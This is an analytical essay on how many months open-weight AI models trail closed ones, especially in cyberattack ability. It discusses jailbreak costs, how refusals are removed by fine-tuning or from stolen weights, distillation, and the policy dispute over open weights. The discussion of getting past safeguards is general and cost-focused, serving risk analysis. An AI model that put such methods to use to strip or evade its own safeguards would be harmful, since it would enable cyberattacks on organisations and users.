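The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in December 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. Open models took about four months to match closed ones on well-known benchmarks in subjects such as maths and coding, and up to eight months on a measure of how long a task a model can complete. As explanations for the difference, AISI suggested that developers of open models may tune them more heavily for popular benchmarks, or that these models may struggle more with long tasks.

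In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured more systematically how far open models lag behind closed ones. For each day since the start of the year, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. It rose to six months if the open model's estimated score had to be higher than the closed model's.

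Both figures may be too low. Epoch AI points out that leading companies don't always release their best models, and that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see. *How far behind are open models* found that they trail closed models by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. An attacker's task is more like a private benchmark, because no developer has tuned a model for it.

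Estimates for cyberattacks are similar. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, the best open model, GLM-5.2 from Z.AI, matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The simulation had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

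In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar estimate for the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a delay outside cyberattacks, of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent estimate of the lag, based on a comparison of models' benchmark scores on 3 December. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

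AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open models would match the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models had made in the spring. Open models did so before the end of the year. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed about equally on three new simulated networks with stronger security, although neither completed the hardest. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

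AISI concludes that the delay has stayed roughly the same since July, while the models anyone can download have become better at cyber tasks. For an attacker who uses an open model directly, that improvement matters more than whether the delay is five or six months.

### Attackers need only an adequate model

An attacker doesn't need the best model, only one that can do the job. Let Cᵢ be the ability of model i, and Kᵢ the cost of using it without its safeguards. For a task that requires ability q, the attacker pays

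the lowest Kᵢ among models with Cᵢ ≥ q

Making a model more robust raises the attacker's cost only if that model was the cheapest one capable enough for the attack. The table below compares three hypothetical models: an altered open model with an ability of 60, a weakly defended closed model with 70, and a well-defended closed model with 80. The prices are loosely based on FAR.AI's figures for jailbreaks and on the shared cost of removing an open model's refusals.

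| Ability the task needs | Attacker's cost now | If the best-defended model becomes twice as hard to jailbreak | If an open model reaches 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | under $1 | under $1 | under $1 |
| 65 | $300 | $300 | under $1 |
| 75 | $14,000 | $28,000 | under $1 |

The extra robustness helps only with tasks that no other model can do, and only until an open model catches up. Anthropic made a similar argument when it defended Fable 5 in June, saying that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other public models. That is reassuring about one jailbreak, but it also means that everyone's protection against a given misuse depends on the least robust model that can do the task.

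Attackers may not need to remove an open model's refusals. When AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not block any of the offensive cyber work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a similar imbalance between capability and safety in GLM-5.2.

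Open models can also be much cheaper to run. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices in July, one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. This is a large advantage, but only on tasks where DeepSeek has some chance of success. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on short tasks but fell well behind it on the long simulated attack.

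Open models are already good enough for some serious attacks, so these attacks would remain possible even if closed models were jailbreak-proof. Developers of open-source software often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

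For some tasks, no open model is good enough, so an attacker still has to get past a closed model's defences. An attacker who can wait a few months has much less reason to try.

### What the delay buys

The safeguards on Anthropic's June models show how an adaptation buffer works. At first, only trusted partners could use the full cyber ability of Mythos 5. By November, anyone with enough hardware could run an open model that matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. For this kind of attack, the safeguards gave defenders about five months of access that most attackers lacked.

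The buffer ends when attackers get the ability cheaply from any source. If a cheap jailbreak of the closed model becomes available after J months, and an equally capable open model after L months, the buffer lasts for

min(J, L)

With L at five months, a closed model whose safeguards fail after one month gives society only one month to prepare. Better robustness training could extend that to five months, but safeguards that held for two years would give no more time to prepare for that ability. This limits how much the public can gain from a more robust closed model, whatever the source of the robustness. The developer can benefit for longer because it still avoids the cost and embarrassment of its own product being misused.

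The delay before open models catch up also starts again with each new closed model. By the time open models match the closed models released in June, those released in December may have new abilities that need protecting. A developer can keep attackers several months behind indefinitely, as long as they can't jailbreak its newest model. This is useful if defenders mainly need to stay ahead, but much less so if some level of ability is dangerous whenever attackers get it.

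Whether a few months is enough depends on how people use them. AISI wants organisations to improve basic security and adopt AI-enhanced defences in that time. In October 2026, after a wave of serious software vulnerabilities known as "Black October", Lambert reconsidered his view of these risks in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). His best guess was that more people and money were going into fixing software, and he took reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system was working. But if those teams are already overstretched, they may not be able to do much more in the next five months.

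Lee's result also suggests that the buffer helps only once defenders have delivered an update as well as written it, because publishing a fix reveals the weakness to attackers. A fast software company can do both in days. Defences against a new disease would probably take much longer than the current delay, since countries would have to build up things like vaccine production and controls on who can order dangerous genetic material.

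### Copying and stealing capability

Developers of open models don't have to discover everything themselves, which shortens the delay. One shortcut is distillation, which here means training on the answers of a competitor's model. The Center for AI Safety reports that in 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, of trying to "illicitly" extract Claude's capabilities through almost 29 million exchanges. Anthropic competes with Alibaba, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much any Qwen model learned from them.

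At an assumed 1,000 tokens each, 29 million exchanges would contain 29 billion tokens. That is far too little to replace ordinary training, since O'Brien and colleagues used 550 billion tokens to train a fairly small model from scratch. But it would be a very large dataset for fine-tuning a model that already has general knowledge.

Distillation copies how a model answers, but not the separate classifiers, account bans or staff who investigate misuse. The new model may learn some refusals if the answers include them, but anyone with its weights can train them away. So a distilled model could be poorly defended even if it copied a well-defended model's behaviour perfectly.

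The closed model's robustness may still limit what others can copy. If it refuses to write attack code, developers who train on its outputs get no examples of attack code. This could be one reason why Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, a gap that The Decoder suggests distillation may explain. If so, robustness training would protect the closed model and also lengthen the delay before open models catch up in the most dangerous subjects. The evidence for this is thin. Open models could also lag on difficult cyber tasks because the tasks are long or differ from the public benchmarks that developers tune for.

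Robustness against jailbreaks doesn't stop someone from copying a model's general abilities. A request to solve a maths problem or repair a program is harmless in itself, so the model should answer it. The developer has to detect copying from patterns across many accounts, and can make the copied answers less useful by hiding the model's reasoning. These defences require control of the service, and a more capable model may be more attractive to copy.

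Someone who stole a model's weights could remove its trained refusals as easily as from an open-weight model and run it without monitors. For that attacker, the delay would shrink to the time the theft took, and it would shrink for everyone else if the thief published the weights. Robustness training offers no protection against this, so a developer that makes its model very hard to jailbreak but guards the weights poorly could lose most of the benefit.

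### The dispute over open weights

The case for restricting the most capable open models is that fewer safeguards remain to absorb the risk once people can use them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls for more cautious thresholds for open models for this reason. It also notes that a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one, which gives developers a reason to wait when they are unsure. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that developers release a model openly only when credible evidence shows they can control its risks, with stricter conditions for more capable models.

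Restriction works only if the safeguards on closed models hold during the extra time, defenders use that time well, and other developers follow the same rules. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. The weakest-model argument therefore applies to companies and countries too. If American developers alone stopped releasing weights, Raschka's estimate of the delay would stay at 93 days, because the best open model is Chinese. If the only open models were American, the estimate would be 177 days. That would nearly double the time to prepare, but it would require Chinese developers to cooperate, and copies of their existing models would stay in circulation.

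Supporters of open weights argue that defenders need these models too. A hospital or bank can run one on its own computers, adapt it to its systems and use it to look for weaknesses without sending sensitive data to another company. Some safety research also requires access to the weights, including AISI's own work on understanding what happens inside models. Once a defender has a copy of an open model, nobody else can change it or take it away. By contrast, a decision by one government led to the suspension of Fable 5 in June, and users all over the world lost access for more than two weeks.

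These benefits are real, but they should be measured against what defenders could get from closed models. A security team with trusted access to a leading closed model is several months ahead of one that uses only open models. Open weights add the most for defenders who can't get or afford such access, or who can't send their data to an outside provider. Open release makes the world safer overall only if these defenders gain more from it than attackers do. That is plausible in cybersecurity, because both sides look for the same flaws and defenders can fix the ones they find. It is less plausible for biological weapons, because defenders have no equivalent way to use the model to remove the weakness.

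*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) raises a different objection, that restrictions may push people towards unmonitored providers and hardware. Restrictions would be especially hard on poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud computing regions, and most countries can't train a leading model, so adapting someone else's weights may be their only way to have an AI system they control. As evidence that restrictions push people elsewhere, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their employees were using banned AI tools. Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but neither is about restrictions on open weights, and a restriction can make misuse rarer even if some people evade it.

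Gomes also argues that restricting open weights misses the real weakness, fine-tuning, which can remove a closed model's safeguards too. Researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents. This is a good argument for stronger checks on customers' fine-tuning. But the developer of a closed model at least has such checks and its monitors, so the model is still harder to misuse than an open one.

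His alternative is to build controls into AI chips. A chip might record large training runs or refuse to run a heavy workload without authorisation, so that developers could share weights widely without giving up all oversight. The controls would have to work on enough of the world's chips, including the many that people already own, and governments would have to trust whoever checked them. By Gomes's own account, removing safeguards takes negligible computing power, so limits on large workloads would not catch it. Such limits might work better against people running the largest open models, which need many chips at once. They would do little about smaller models, and as those improve, they will be enough for more kinds of misuse.
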